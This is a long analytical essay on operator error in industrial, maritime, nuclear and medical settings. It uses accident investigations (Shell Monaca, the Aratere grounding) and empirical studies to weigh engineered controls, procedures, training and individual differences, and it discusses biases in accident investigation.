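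Crews at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania had cleaned gas valves with water for years without a written procedure, and managers knew of the practice and endorsed it, according to CBS News' *Deadly U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works explosion "should never have happened"*. On 11 August 2025, a 70-year-old valve broke while workers were cleaning it this way. The gas exploded, killing two people and injuring 11. The valve was rated for 50 pounds of pressure, and the pump truck could produce far more. Drew Sahli, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's lead investigator, could not say for certain why no valve had failed before. This one must have been closed or nearly closed, which kept the water from escaping. The valves that earlier crews cleaned may have been open a little further.

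Staffing can drift in the same way, because a plant usually keeps running after it loses a post. At Texas City, the CSB found that the operator at the control board was running three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. BP's investigators found that supervisors were absent during key stages of the start-up and that it was unclear who was in charge. A tired operator watching three units would find it harder to notice that a tower was too full, and a supervisor was less likely to catch the problem.

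Rasmussen's account is persuasive but hard to test, because after any accident one can say that work had drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the behaviour he described in a computer simulation, which suggests that the pressures he named would be enough to cause drift. To find out whether a particular organisation is drifting, someone has to compare its practice with its procedures repeatedly, before an accident.

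Rasmussen doubted that managers could stop drift by correcting each departure from the rules. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and give people practice working near them. Another approach is to choose safeguards that depend less on what people do from day to day.

### Ranking safeguards by what they ask of people

Safety engineers rank safeguards in what they call the hierarchy of controls. The full version has more levels, but the most important differences are these:

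| Safeguard | Example | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | Storing no flammable gas on the site | Nothing, after the change |
| Engineered control | An interlock that keeps two valves from being open together | Maintain it and leave it switched on |
| Administrative control | A rule, a checklist, a warning sign, a response to an alarm | Know it, remember it and follow it every time |

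ISHN's *Updating valves would have prevented serious ExxonMobil worker injuries* describes an older type of valve at an oil refinery. The bracket supporting its gearbox was attached to parts that held in the pressure, so a worker who removed the bracket could release the contents of the pipe. A sign could have warned workers, but a better valve would have made the mistake impossible, and the refinery had already fitted one in about 97 per cent of cases. The CSB concluded that replacing the rest would have prevented the injuries.

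Engineered controls still need people to look after them. Leveson points to the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, a device for sealing the well in an emergency. It had redundant parts to make it reliable, but pressure to save time and money led to poor maintenance and delays in replacing its batteries. At the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, closed valves could cut a vessel off from its pressure relief device. ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire* explains that the company relied on administrative controls to keep those valves in the right position. The relief device was an engineered control, but it worked only if people followed the rules about the valves.

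Administrative controls can also seem much stronger in combination than they are. Suppose a plant has 11 of them against one hazard, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion times. But the same few people carry out most of them, with the same training and the same beliefs about the job. Suppose that on one occasion in a hundred the crew faces an unfamiliar task that nobody recognises as dangerous, and that each control then fails nine times in ten. The chance that all of them fail is now

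P = (1 − s)qⁿ + s·rⁿ = 0.99 × 0.1¹¹ + 0.01 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.3%

where s is the share of bad occasions, q and r are each control's chance of failure on good and bad ones, and n is the number of controls. That is about 1 in 320. Adding nine more administrative controls would lower it only to about 1 in 820. Adding one interlock that fails one time in a hundred, for reasons unconnected with the crew, would lower it to about 1 in 32,000.

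### Eleven controls at Monaca

Shell had 11 administrative controls against one hazard at its plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, where seven furnaces heat ethane to make ethylene for plastics. The process leaves a solid carbon residue, coke, which collects in a large pipe called a coke trap. In April 2025, Shell decided to clean the traps on all seven furnaces for the first time, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). To clean the trap on Furnace 5, workers closed two motor-operated valves in series on the line between the furnace and a quench tower, which held flammable gas from the furnaces still running. Either valve, when shut, kept the gas from flowing back into Furnace 5.

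On 4 June 2025, a process control engineer with limited knowledge of the process began reopening the line, a task the engineer had never done before. The screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, and the software did not prompt for confirmation (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). The engineer opened the wrong valve, a slip in Reason's terms.

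*Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the CSB's findings, gives more detail. The intended valve was near the bottom of the screen, but when the engineer entered a debugging mode, the display refreshed and jumped back to the top, where the other valve was. An alarm went off when that valve began to move. The operators were expecting a valve with almost the same name to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. The intended valve also opened later.

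With both valves open, gas flowed back into the furnace, where pilot flames were burning. The gas exploded about six minutes later, after about 641 pounds had built up, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Shell put the damage at $95 million.

Shell knew about the hazard and had assessed it as potentially fatal. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell's analysis relied on two administrative controls in particular, a start-up procedure and the operators' response to a high-methane alarm. On the day, the alarm was suppressed and the crew was not using the start-up procedure. Shell did not consider the job a start-up, so it had no exclusion zone around the furnace. The same judgement may also explain why the crew was not using the procedure.

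The company that licensed the furnace design had supplied engineered controls against backflow, but Shell had not set them up to work while both valves were closed for maintenance. Its analysts had judged that further engineering would cost far too much for the risk it removed. The $95 million bill from the explosion does not prove them wrong, since they could not have known it would happen, but their comparison assumed that the existing safeguards would be working. Shell had also isolated furnaces and returned them to service 19 times without an accident, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it might have seemed. Even if the operation went wrong 15 per cent of the time, 19 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20.

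The CSB listed the choice of engineer as a contributing factor, and someone with more experience might well have noticed the mistake. But both recommendations in its report, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), are about equipment. The CSB recommended that Shell find every serious hazard at the unit that is guarded against only by administrative controls, and replace or supplement those controls with a safer design or an engineered control. It also recommended that Shell install an engineered control against backflow that works whenever the furnace is in use, including during maintenance. Shell has since added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if the furnace-side valve is open by mistake. An engineer could still click on the wrong valve, but that alone would no longer open the whole path.

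### A like-for-like replacement on the *Aratere*

The engineer at Monaca was new to the task. The officers on the *Aratere*, a ferry between New Zealand's two main islands, were experienced, but the ship's steering control system was new. The operator, Interislander, had replaced the old one in May 2024 because spare parts were becoming hard to find. The new system linked the rudders to five consoles on the bridge, including the wheel and the autopilot.

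*Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, describes a small difference between the old and new systems. On the old system, an officer could transfer control to another console whatever the settings, but on the new one the button worked only if the rudder commands at the two consoles were within 2 degrees of each other. In an emergency, a person at the wheel could force the transfer from the autopilot by holding the button down for five seconds. Nobody had taught the crew about the 2-degree limit or the five-second override.

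The ferry made 83 crossings in the next three weeks. The crew normally followed the good practice of matching the controls before a transfer, so the button usually worked and they didn't notice the difference. They did recall one earlier transfer that had gone wrong in a similar way.

On the evening of 21 June 2024, the ferry left Picton with 48 people aboard. The officer acting as pilot pressed a button on the autopilot, expecting a 3-degree turn. The ship had passed the point for that turn 36 seconds earlier, so the autopilot began the next turn in its program, a 34-degree turn towards the shore. After 31 seconds the captain on duty, known as the night master, noticed and ordered the wheel hard over the other way. The helmsman pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. Another officer tried the same button, and the night master tried a different console.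 To take control, they first had to match the autopilot by turning the wheel towards the shore, which nobody would think of doing without knowing the rule.

About a minute after the night master's order, the crew engaged a separate pair of tillers that bypassed the normal controls, and the rudders responded. The ship ran aground within another 44 seconds. Nobody was hurt. TAIC judged it very likely (its term for a probability above 90 per cent) that a crew trained on the new system would have regained control in time.

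Interislander had several chances to provide that training. The first project manager wrote on a change form that the bridge crew would need instruction from the manufacturer, Kongsberg. Nobody followed this up, and the contract with Kongsberg excluded technical advice. A contractor recommended a ship-specific manual, but by then the project had no overall manager and nobody acted on the recommendation. During sea trials, a Kongsberg technician gave one captain a "5-minute handover". That captain, who was not on the bridge the night of the grounding, passed on their understanding when there was an opportunity.

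Interislander regarded the new system as a like-for-like replacement, and its procedure for managing changes excluded such replacements. The description was correct by the usual definition in shipping, because the new equipment did the same job to the same standard. But that definition did not cover how people operate the equipment, so Interislander could arguably have followed its procedure fully without ever comparing the two systems from the crew's point of view.

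In July 2025, more than a year after the grounding, the crew again had trouble taking over from the autopilot, and this time only one rudder switched to manual control. Interislander knew about the 2-degree limit by then. Kongsberg widened it to 15 degrees and added a display of the system's status. Training would probably have prevented the grounding, but the second incident suggests that it was a poor long-term solution for a control that required such precision in an emergency.

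### Where strict procedures work

People who believe in rules and discipline can also cite the *Aratere*. Interislander's procedures called for a briefing before departure and for a co-pilot to check the pilot's actions and the ship's position. That evening the briefing was inadequate. The night master moved the usual co-pilot to other duties and took over the role while also supervising the pilot, a captain who was refamiliarising with the ship. Five people were on the bridge, but nobody's only job was to check the pilot. TAIC judged it very likely that the crew would have avoided the turn, or caught it sooner, if they had followed the procedures.

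This is a serious reason not to dismiss procedures as paperwork. But it does not show that this crew was unusually careless, because nobody knows how many of the 83 uneventful crossings began with an equally thin briefing. Interislander's own procedures required it to assess each ship's navigation practices every year, and TAIC found little evidence that it had done so recently. Without those assessments, managers had little chance of learning that the crew was not following its procedures.

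The best evidence that procedures save lives comes from medicine. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported on eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. When hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily have been chance (Urbach et al., 2014). The 2009 study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to its result. The Ontario hospitals also had less room to improve, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

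A checklist is most likely to prevent lapses of memory when its author can foresee the situation, the steps take seconds, and a colleague will notice if someone skips one. Rules also work well for coordinating people. A pilot who announces each action before taking it gives the co-pilot a chance to object, but only if both expect the announcement.

Some hazards are hard to control except through procedures. In October 2024, contractors at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, had to open a section of pipe that had been made safe. They instead opened a nearby one full of hydrogen sulphide, and two workers died. Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases* reports that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found departures from established procedures. A refinery can hardly fit an interlock to every flange, so somebody has to identify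 the right one each time. The CSB recommended guidance on marking equipment before workers open it, which would make those procedures easier to follow.

Following a rule strictly helps much less in a situation that its writer did not foresee. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency pumps because their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill, and more discipline would have made them more likely to cut the pumps back.

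## How much of operator error the environment explains

At Three Mile Island, a light showing the valve's real position would probably have done more good than stricter discipline, but we can't infer from one accident how often that is true. Leveson claims that surroundings influence error and that changing them works better than reward and punishment. A third claim, between these two, is that surroundings account for most of the variation in error, so that when one operator errs and another doesn't, the reason is usually their circumstances.

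These claims need different evidence. A researcher can show that the environment influences error by keeping the people the same and changing the conditions. Measuring how much of the variation in error comes from the environment requires comparing different people as well as different conditions. Finding the best remedy requires comparing remedies, because a common cause of error may be impossible to change, while a minor one may be easy to remove.

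### The same crews with worse information

In late 2006, fourteen crews of licensed reactor operators from one plant took part in an experiment on a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how they handled accidents that the researchers had prepared in easier and harder versions. The crews did not know in advance what would go wrong.

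| Task | Failed, easier version | Failed, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a damaged steam generator in time | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Notice a leaking relief valve and block it within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and the crew has to work out which generator is damaged and isolate it. In the easier version of the scenario, radiation readings pointed to the leak. In the harder one, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings were missing, so the crews had to rely mainly on a rising water level. Half the crews took too long to identify and isolate the damaged generator, although all of them eventually did.

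The emergency cooling task began with a loss of feedwater. Under the procedure, crews had to start cooling the reactor by another route when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stuck above 12 per cent, so the screen could never show that this condition had been met. Three crews still started in time, but two of them only because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition for starting. Only one crew realised in time that the gauges were faulty and acted on this, and it had gained some minutes by being slow at an earlier step. In another crew, the operators suspected the gauges but their supervisor disagreed.

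The relief valve task closely resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve kept leaking after the crew had ordered it shut. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, and all seven closed a second valve behind it. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed it closed, and none of them dealt with the leak within five minutes. If the indicator had made no difference and the same seven crews would have failed anyway, the probability of all seven being in the group with the misleading indicator by chance would have been 1 in 3,432.

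These results show that the environment influences error even among trained professionals working on a whole plant. They are less useful for estimating how often crews fail in real accidents, because the researchers designed some of the tasks to be very hard, the crews worked without one of their usual members, and the screens differed from the panels at their own plant. Failure meant missing a time limit, and all seven crews that let the steam generators run dry still started the emergency cooling before the reactor core would have suffered damage.

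The crews also differed widely under identical conditions. In the harder version of the tube rupture, they took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds to lower the reactor's pressure, with times ranging from 2 minutes 22 seconds to 16 minutes 26 seconds. The slowest crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump. The NRC found that leadership and coordination separated the good crews from the poor ones on this task, but experience did not. Leadership and coordination are properties of the crew, and rewiring a gauge would not have improved them.

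### Turning surroundings into a probability

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant need a probability for each important human error, and they get it from human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis. Its manual, by David Gertman and colleagues (2005), has the catalogue number NUREG/CR-6883. An analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for a simple action, and then rates eight performance-shaping factors, the features of a situation that make error more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier. For a diagnosis, the multipliers have these ranges:

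| Factor | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stress | 1 | 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 0.5 | 50 |
| Displays and controls | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 | 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 |

If there is too little time to do the task at all, or the operator is unfit to do it, the analyst skips the multiplication and sets the probability of failure at 1.

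Suppose an operator has barely enough time to diagnose a fault (a multiplier of 10), is under high stress (2) and has poor displays (10). The product is 200, and 200 times 0.01 is 2, which is impossible as a probability. The manual therefore prescribes a correction when three or more factors are unfavourable:

P = pM ÷ [p(M − 1) + 1] = 2 ÷ 2.99 ≈ 0.67

where p is the starting probability and M the product of the multipliers. This is the same as multiplying the odds of an error by 200, from 1 to 99 up to 200 to 99. The rule has an odd consequence if one follows it to the letter. With only the short time and the poor displays, there are two unfavourable factors, no correction applies, and the answer is 0.01 × 100, or certain failure. Adding stress lowers the calculated risk to 67 per cent.

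The manual does not explain clearly where its multipliers come from. Ronald Boring and Harold Blackman tried to trace them two years later in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most of the values go back to a 1983 handbook for an older method by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who relied heavily on expert judgement. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still list scarce data and dependence on expert judgement among the main limits on progress in the field.

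Citing a SPAR-H result as evidence for the environmental view would therefore be circular. Bad displays can multiply the risk by 50 and inexperience only by 10 because the method's developers chose those values, and the calculation assumes they are right.

Leveson has the more basic objection that breaking behaviour into separate decisions and actions, and studying these apart from their setting, is a poor way to understand it. Her example is a helmsman who steers left to avoid another ship, keeps correcting for wind and current, and has to change the plan when the other ship turns. It is hard to pick out one decision in that process and give it a probability of being wrong. SPAR-H accounts for the setting through its eight factors, but treats it as fixed while the operator works. At Halden it was not fixed, because the crew that lowered the pressure slowly gave itself more time to notice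 the faulty gauges. Its poor performance on one step therefore made success on the next more likely.

### Thirteen teams of forecasters

The main purpose of the Halden experiment was to test methods of this kind. Thirteen teams produced 14 sets of predictions without seeing how the crews had performed. The teams had detailed descriptions of the scenarios, yet their probabilities for the same task in the tube rupture accidents typically differed by a factor of up to 100, even after the NRC excluded the highest and lowest. For the loss of feedwater, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more.

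The least accurate predictions were for the hardest tasks, and many of these were too optimistic. One team estimated a 2.5 per cent chance that a crew would miss the leaking relief valve hidden by the misleading indicator, but all seven crews missed it. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a user could not correct for its bias. For the easy tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about which predictions were right. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01 and 13 per cent.

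SPAR-H estimates can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Of the two teams that used the method, one treated the misleading instruments as a matter of complexity, for which the highest multiplier is 5, and the other as a problem with the displays, for which it is 50. The manual arguably allows both. It is also unclear whether following a procedure counts as a diagnosis or an action, a choice that changes the starting probability tenfold. In an extreme case, two analysts assessing the same operators facing the same screen could calculate error probabilities of 0.5 per cent (0.001 × 5) and 50 per cent (0.01 × 50).

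Most methods also assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail at the next opportunity. The crews that let the steam generators run dry did better at their next opportunity than this assumption implied. Once the generators were empty, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault much easier to notice. The crews were no more capable than before, but they had more time and better information.

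Taken together, the forecasts ranked the hardest tube rupture tasks in roughly the right order, and most teams gave the masked feedwater task a failure rate above 10 per cent. Teams that described in words how a crew might go wrong often foresaw what happened, although their probabilities were no more accurate. An engineer could reasonably use such an analysis to find the weak points in a control room, but would have much less reason to trust the failure probability it produced.

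### What happened when workplaces changed

Simulator studies can show that the environment influences error, but comparing remedies requires results from real work. Safety engineers have often ranked remedies by argument alone. Dulac and colleagues, for instance, recommend interlocks, colour coding and plugs that fit only the right socket, and rate such measures above backup equipment, but give no error rates. The fall in coupling deaths on American railways supports their view, and hospitals have since provided more carefully measured cases.

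In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) studied a Boston hospital where nurses began scanning the patient's wristband and the drug before giving a dose. The computer warned the nurse if they did not match the doctor's order. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards with and without the system. Excluding doses given at the wrong time, nurses made errors in 11.5 per cent of doses without it and 6.8 per cent with it. The share of doses with an error that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. The hospital did not assign wards to the system at random, and it introduced electronic records together with the scanners, so the scanners may not explain the whole reduction. Still, the hospital kept its nurses and changed their equipment, and the error rate fell by about 40 per cent.

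Nurses also found ways round such systems. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, counted 15 kinds, such as sticking copies of patients' bar codes on a cart or a door frame and scanning those. Some of the causes were unreadable labels, missing wristbands and flat batteries. At the hospitals they studied, nurses overrode alerts for about 10 per cent of medications. Buying scanners changes nurses' working environment only for as long as the hospital maintains the equipment.

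Changes to the environment can also increase errors. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned junior doctors in two intensive care units to a traditional schedule or to one without shifts of 24 hours or more. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* reported 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. Landrigan and a larger group tested a similar change in six children's intensive care units and published the opposite result in 2020. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days without the long shifts and 79 with them. Doctors on the shorter shifts were presumably better rested, but they had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and so less time for each. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the increase in errors disappeared.

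Some remedies aimed at people have worked just as well. In *Use of Simulation-Based Education to Reduce Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (2009), Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues had junior doctors practise inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein, on a simulator until they reached a set standard. In the intensive care unit where those doctors then worked, infections fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. There was no such fall in a comparable unit in the same hospital whose doctors had not had the training. The proportional improvement was larger than with bar codes, though infections and medication errors are different kinds of outcome.

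Penalties do work for some behaviour. *Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (Cecilia Wilson and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies and found that deaths and serious injuries from crashes near the cameras generally fell, by 11 to 44 per cent in the studies that measured them. Speeding is usually a choice, so a driver can respond to the threat of a fine.

### Some people do err more

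The case for individual differences is strongest in surgery, where manual skill matters and the same operation happens thousands of times. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, asked 20 Michigan surgeons each to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The researchers compared the ratings with outcomes for 10,343 patients. The lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5 per cent of operations, compared with 5.2 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26 and 0.05 per cent respectively.

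The surgeons chose the videos themselves, and presumably chose good ones, which makes the differences more striking. The surgeons' surroundings may still explain part of the gap. The highest-rated surgeons did about three times as many of these operations a year as the lowest-rated, so they had more practice and probably more experienced teams. Complications can also occur without error. But only a very large difference between operating theatres could explain a gap of this size, and the raters judged the surgeons' technique, not the hospitals.

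David Studdert and colleagues (2016) looked at malpractice claims in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*. Over ten years, American doctors or their insurers paid 66,426 claims. About 1 per cent of all doctors had two or more paid claims, and these doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the total. This sounds like a few bad doctors causing much of the harm, but some concentration would arise even if every doctor ran the same risk. With roughly 900,000 doctors, the average is λ = 0.074 paid claims each, and the share of claims belonging to doctors with at least two would be

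1 − e^(−λ) ≈ 7%

by chance alone. The actual figure is more than four times as high, so the doctors' risks did differ. Specialty is one reason. Among doctors who already had a paid claim, neurosurgeons were about four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another. After allowing for specialty and other characteristics, Studdert and colleagues still found that doctors with three paid claims were three times as likely to have another as doctors with one. Paid claims are a poor measure of error, however, because most patients harmed by negligence never sue, and some who do sue have not suffered from an error.

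*An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) analysed accidents among 647 women who worked on high-explosive shells during the First World War. The women had about 300 accidents in five weeks. If they had all run the same risk, about eight would have had three or more, but 26 did. Later writers called such people accident-prone and sometimes treated this as a fixed trait. The figures can't establish that, because some women may have had more dangerous jobs or worse machines.

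The 26 women with the worst records, 4 per cent of the factory's workforce, had about 28 per cent of the accidents. But part of their record was bad luck, which would not continue. If each woman is modelled as having her own steady accident rate, replacing the 26 with average workers would cut accidents in the next five weeks by only about 8 per cent. Most of the remaining accidents would happen to women whose records had shown no sign of higher risk. Ellen Visser and colleagues (2007) reviewed 79 studies in *Accident Proneness, Does It Exist?* and also found more people with repeated accidents than chance would produce, but the studies defined accidents so differently that the size of the effect is uncertain.

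### Most of the variation?

With evidence on both conditions and people, we can try to test the claim that the environment explains most of the variation in error. Statisticians often measure this by asking how much of the difference between one attempt and another a factor accounts for. For two groups of equal size with failure rates a and b, and an average of m, the share is

(a − b)² ÷ 4m(1 − m)

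The table applies this formula to the results above, treating the groups as equal in size.

| What differed | Failure rates | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Halden, masked tube rupture | 7% and 50% | 22.5% |
| Halden, stuck level gauges | 0% and 70% | 54% |
| Halden, valve indicator | 0% and 100% | 100% |
| Bar codes on medicines | 6.8% and 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Best- and worst-rated surgeons | 5.2% and 14.5% | 2.4% |

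The valve indicator figure could be used to defend the claim and the tube rupture figure to attack it, but neither applies to operators in general. The Halden researchers decided how misleading to make the instruments, and a milder fault would have reduced the share of error explained by the environment. They also used crews with the same licences from the same plant. Differences between people would have accounted for much more if some crews had lacked reactor experience. People don't account for everything the conditions leave unexplained, either. Each crew attempted each version only once, so a poor result may reflect a lasting weakness or just a bad day.

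The share of variation explained is also a bad guide to action. Bar codes account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the Boston data, because most doses went right with or without them, yet they were associated with a 40 per cent drop in errors. The surgeons' figure is small for the same reason, although the difference between 5.2 and 14.5 per cent matters a great deal to a patient. So the claim that the environment explains most of the variation does not hold in general. It can be true or false of a particular group of people in a particular range of conditions, and anyone testing it would have to specify both before measuring.

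### Does training belong to the environment?

Defenders of the environmental view can reply that the evidence on surgeons fits it. A surgeon's skill comes largely from training, and a hospital decides whom to employ, whom to supervise and who may operate alone. On this view, selection and training are part of the environment, so a surgeon's poor skills reflect failings in the organisation.

This way of thinking is useful to a hospital manager because it leads to action. A manager who hears that a surgeon has three times the usual complication rate should ask why nobody noticed earlier. As an explanation, though, it is seriously flawed, because no result could count against it if good results show that the organisation trained its people well and bad results show that it trained them badly. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory compatible with every possible observation gives us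 no basis for expecting one rather than another. Dekker's rule against stopping at negligence has a similar weakness, but it is a rule for investigators and, unlike a claim about what causes error, doesn't have to be true.

The claim becomes testable again only if we define "environment" beforehand. One workable definition is whatever stays behind when a person leaves the job. This includes displays, staffing, procedures and schedules, but not skill, habits or temperament, regardless of where they came from. We can then check whether people's results stay the same when they change jobs.

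In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a given hospital if the surgeon had recently done more operations there, but recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If practice had improved only the surgeon's technique, the benefit should have appeared at every hospital. Some of what looks like personal skill evidently depends on knowing a particular team and its equipment. The finding concerns only the benefit of recent practice, so it doesn't show that all surgeons would do equally well in the same theatre.

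On this narrower definition, some evidence counts against the environmental view. The doctors who practised on a simulator did better with the same patients, rooms and equipment, so Leveson is wrong if she means that only a change in the surroundings can reduce error for long. She can avoid this objection by counting the training as part of the surroundings, but then a hospital can't use her claim to decide whether to buy better equipment or train its doctors.

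The claim about remedies is a reasonable presumption, but it has exceptions. When competent people with little in common keep making the same error under the same conditions, it makes sense to change the conditions, because their replacements will probably make the error too. All seven crews with the misleading valve indicator missed the leak, and it is hard to imagine a selection test that would have found seven crews who would have noticed it. The presumption is weaker when one person does much worse than colleagues who do the same work with the same equipment. In that case, a new display may not make the person's patients or passengers any safer. To tell these situations apart, an organisation has to know how its other operators perform on ordinary days, but most organisations keep much better records of accidents than of routine work.

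## Investigating an accident beyond the operator's last action

Organisations that keep poor records of routine work learn about operator error mainly from accidents. What they learn depends on where the investigator stops asking why, and many investigators stop at the last person who could have prevented the harm. Stopping there is convenient, and psychologists have measured habits of judgement that make it seem natural.

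### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. One group did not know how the war had ended. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

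| Outcome | Judged likelihood, outcome unknown | Judged likelihood among people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff told four groups different outcomes, three of them false, and each group rated the outcome it was given as more likely than did a group told no outcome. The four groups also disagreed about which facts in the account mattered. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated its likelihood. An investigator who tries to disregard the outcome of an accident therefore can't be sure of having succeeded.

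Experts judging their colleagues have the same difficulty. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They also wrote a second version of each case, which kept the care identical but made a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

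A bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of bad care when nobody recorded what the doctor did. Suppose that 10 per cent of care is poor, and that harm follows 5 per cent of poor care and 1 per cent of good care. Among patients who come to harm, the share who had poor care is

0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

But the anaesthetists had a description of the care, which the outcome could not change. The average effect of hindsight is fairly small. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found that the effect was weaker when people knew the type of task well. That familiarity may protect experienced investigators somewhat, though it did little to protect the anaesthetists.

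### Explaining acts by character

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate what the writers really thought. Some students knew that the writer had been assigned a side. On a scale of support for Castro from 10 to 70, they still placed the writers of favourable essays at 44 and the writers of hostile essays at 23. The psychologist Lee Ross later used the term "fundamental attribution error" for this habit of explaining people's acts by their character and underrating their situation.

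Bertram Malle reviewed 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own acts and how they explain other people's. A difference did appear for negative events, which include accidents. An investigator who concludes that a controller was careless has often inferred the carelessness from the error itself, in which case the conclusion doesn't explain the error.

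Stopping at the operator also has practical advantages. Rasmussen, in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), observed that people who trace an accident backwards tend to stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to remedy. A controller's wrong order is familiar because everyone has made mistakes, and a manager can retrain or replace one person in weeks, while a new signalling system takes years. Blaming the operator also spares the people who designed, paid for or approved the system, some of whom may receive the investigator's report.

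### Rebuilding the operator's situation

Dekker recommends reconstructing the accident in the order it happened, from the operator's point of view. The investigator lists the events with exact times, then asks what the operator could see, knew and was trying to achieve at each moment. The investigator reports what the operator was looking at, rather than that the operator "failed to notice the warning". If the operator's action still makes no sense, the reconstruction is probably missing something.

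An investigation that looks beyond the operator's last action risks being too charitable. A clever investigator can invent a sympathetic story for nearly any act, so each part of the reconstruction needs its own evidence, such as a recording, a copy of the screen or an early interview.

The substitution test provides a check. Neil Johnston, an airline captain and researcher, proposed it in 1995, and Reason made it widely known. It asks whether another competent person, with the same training and the same information, would probably have acted the same way. Reason suggested putting the question to the operator's colleagues. They usually know how the accident ended, however, and there are seldom many of them. If all *n* colleagues say they would have done the same, the true share who would could still be as low as

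0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That is 37 per cent for three colleagues and 74 per cent for ten.

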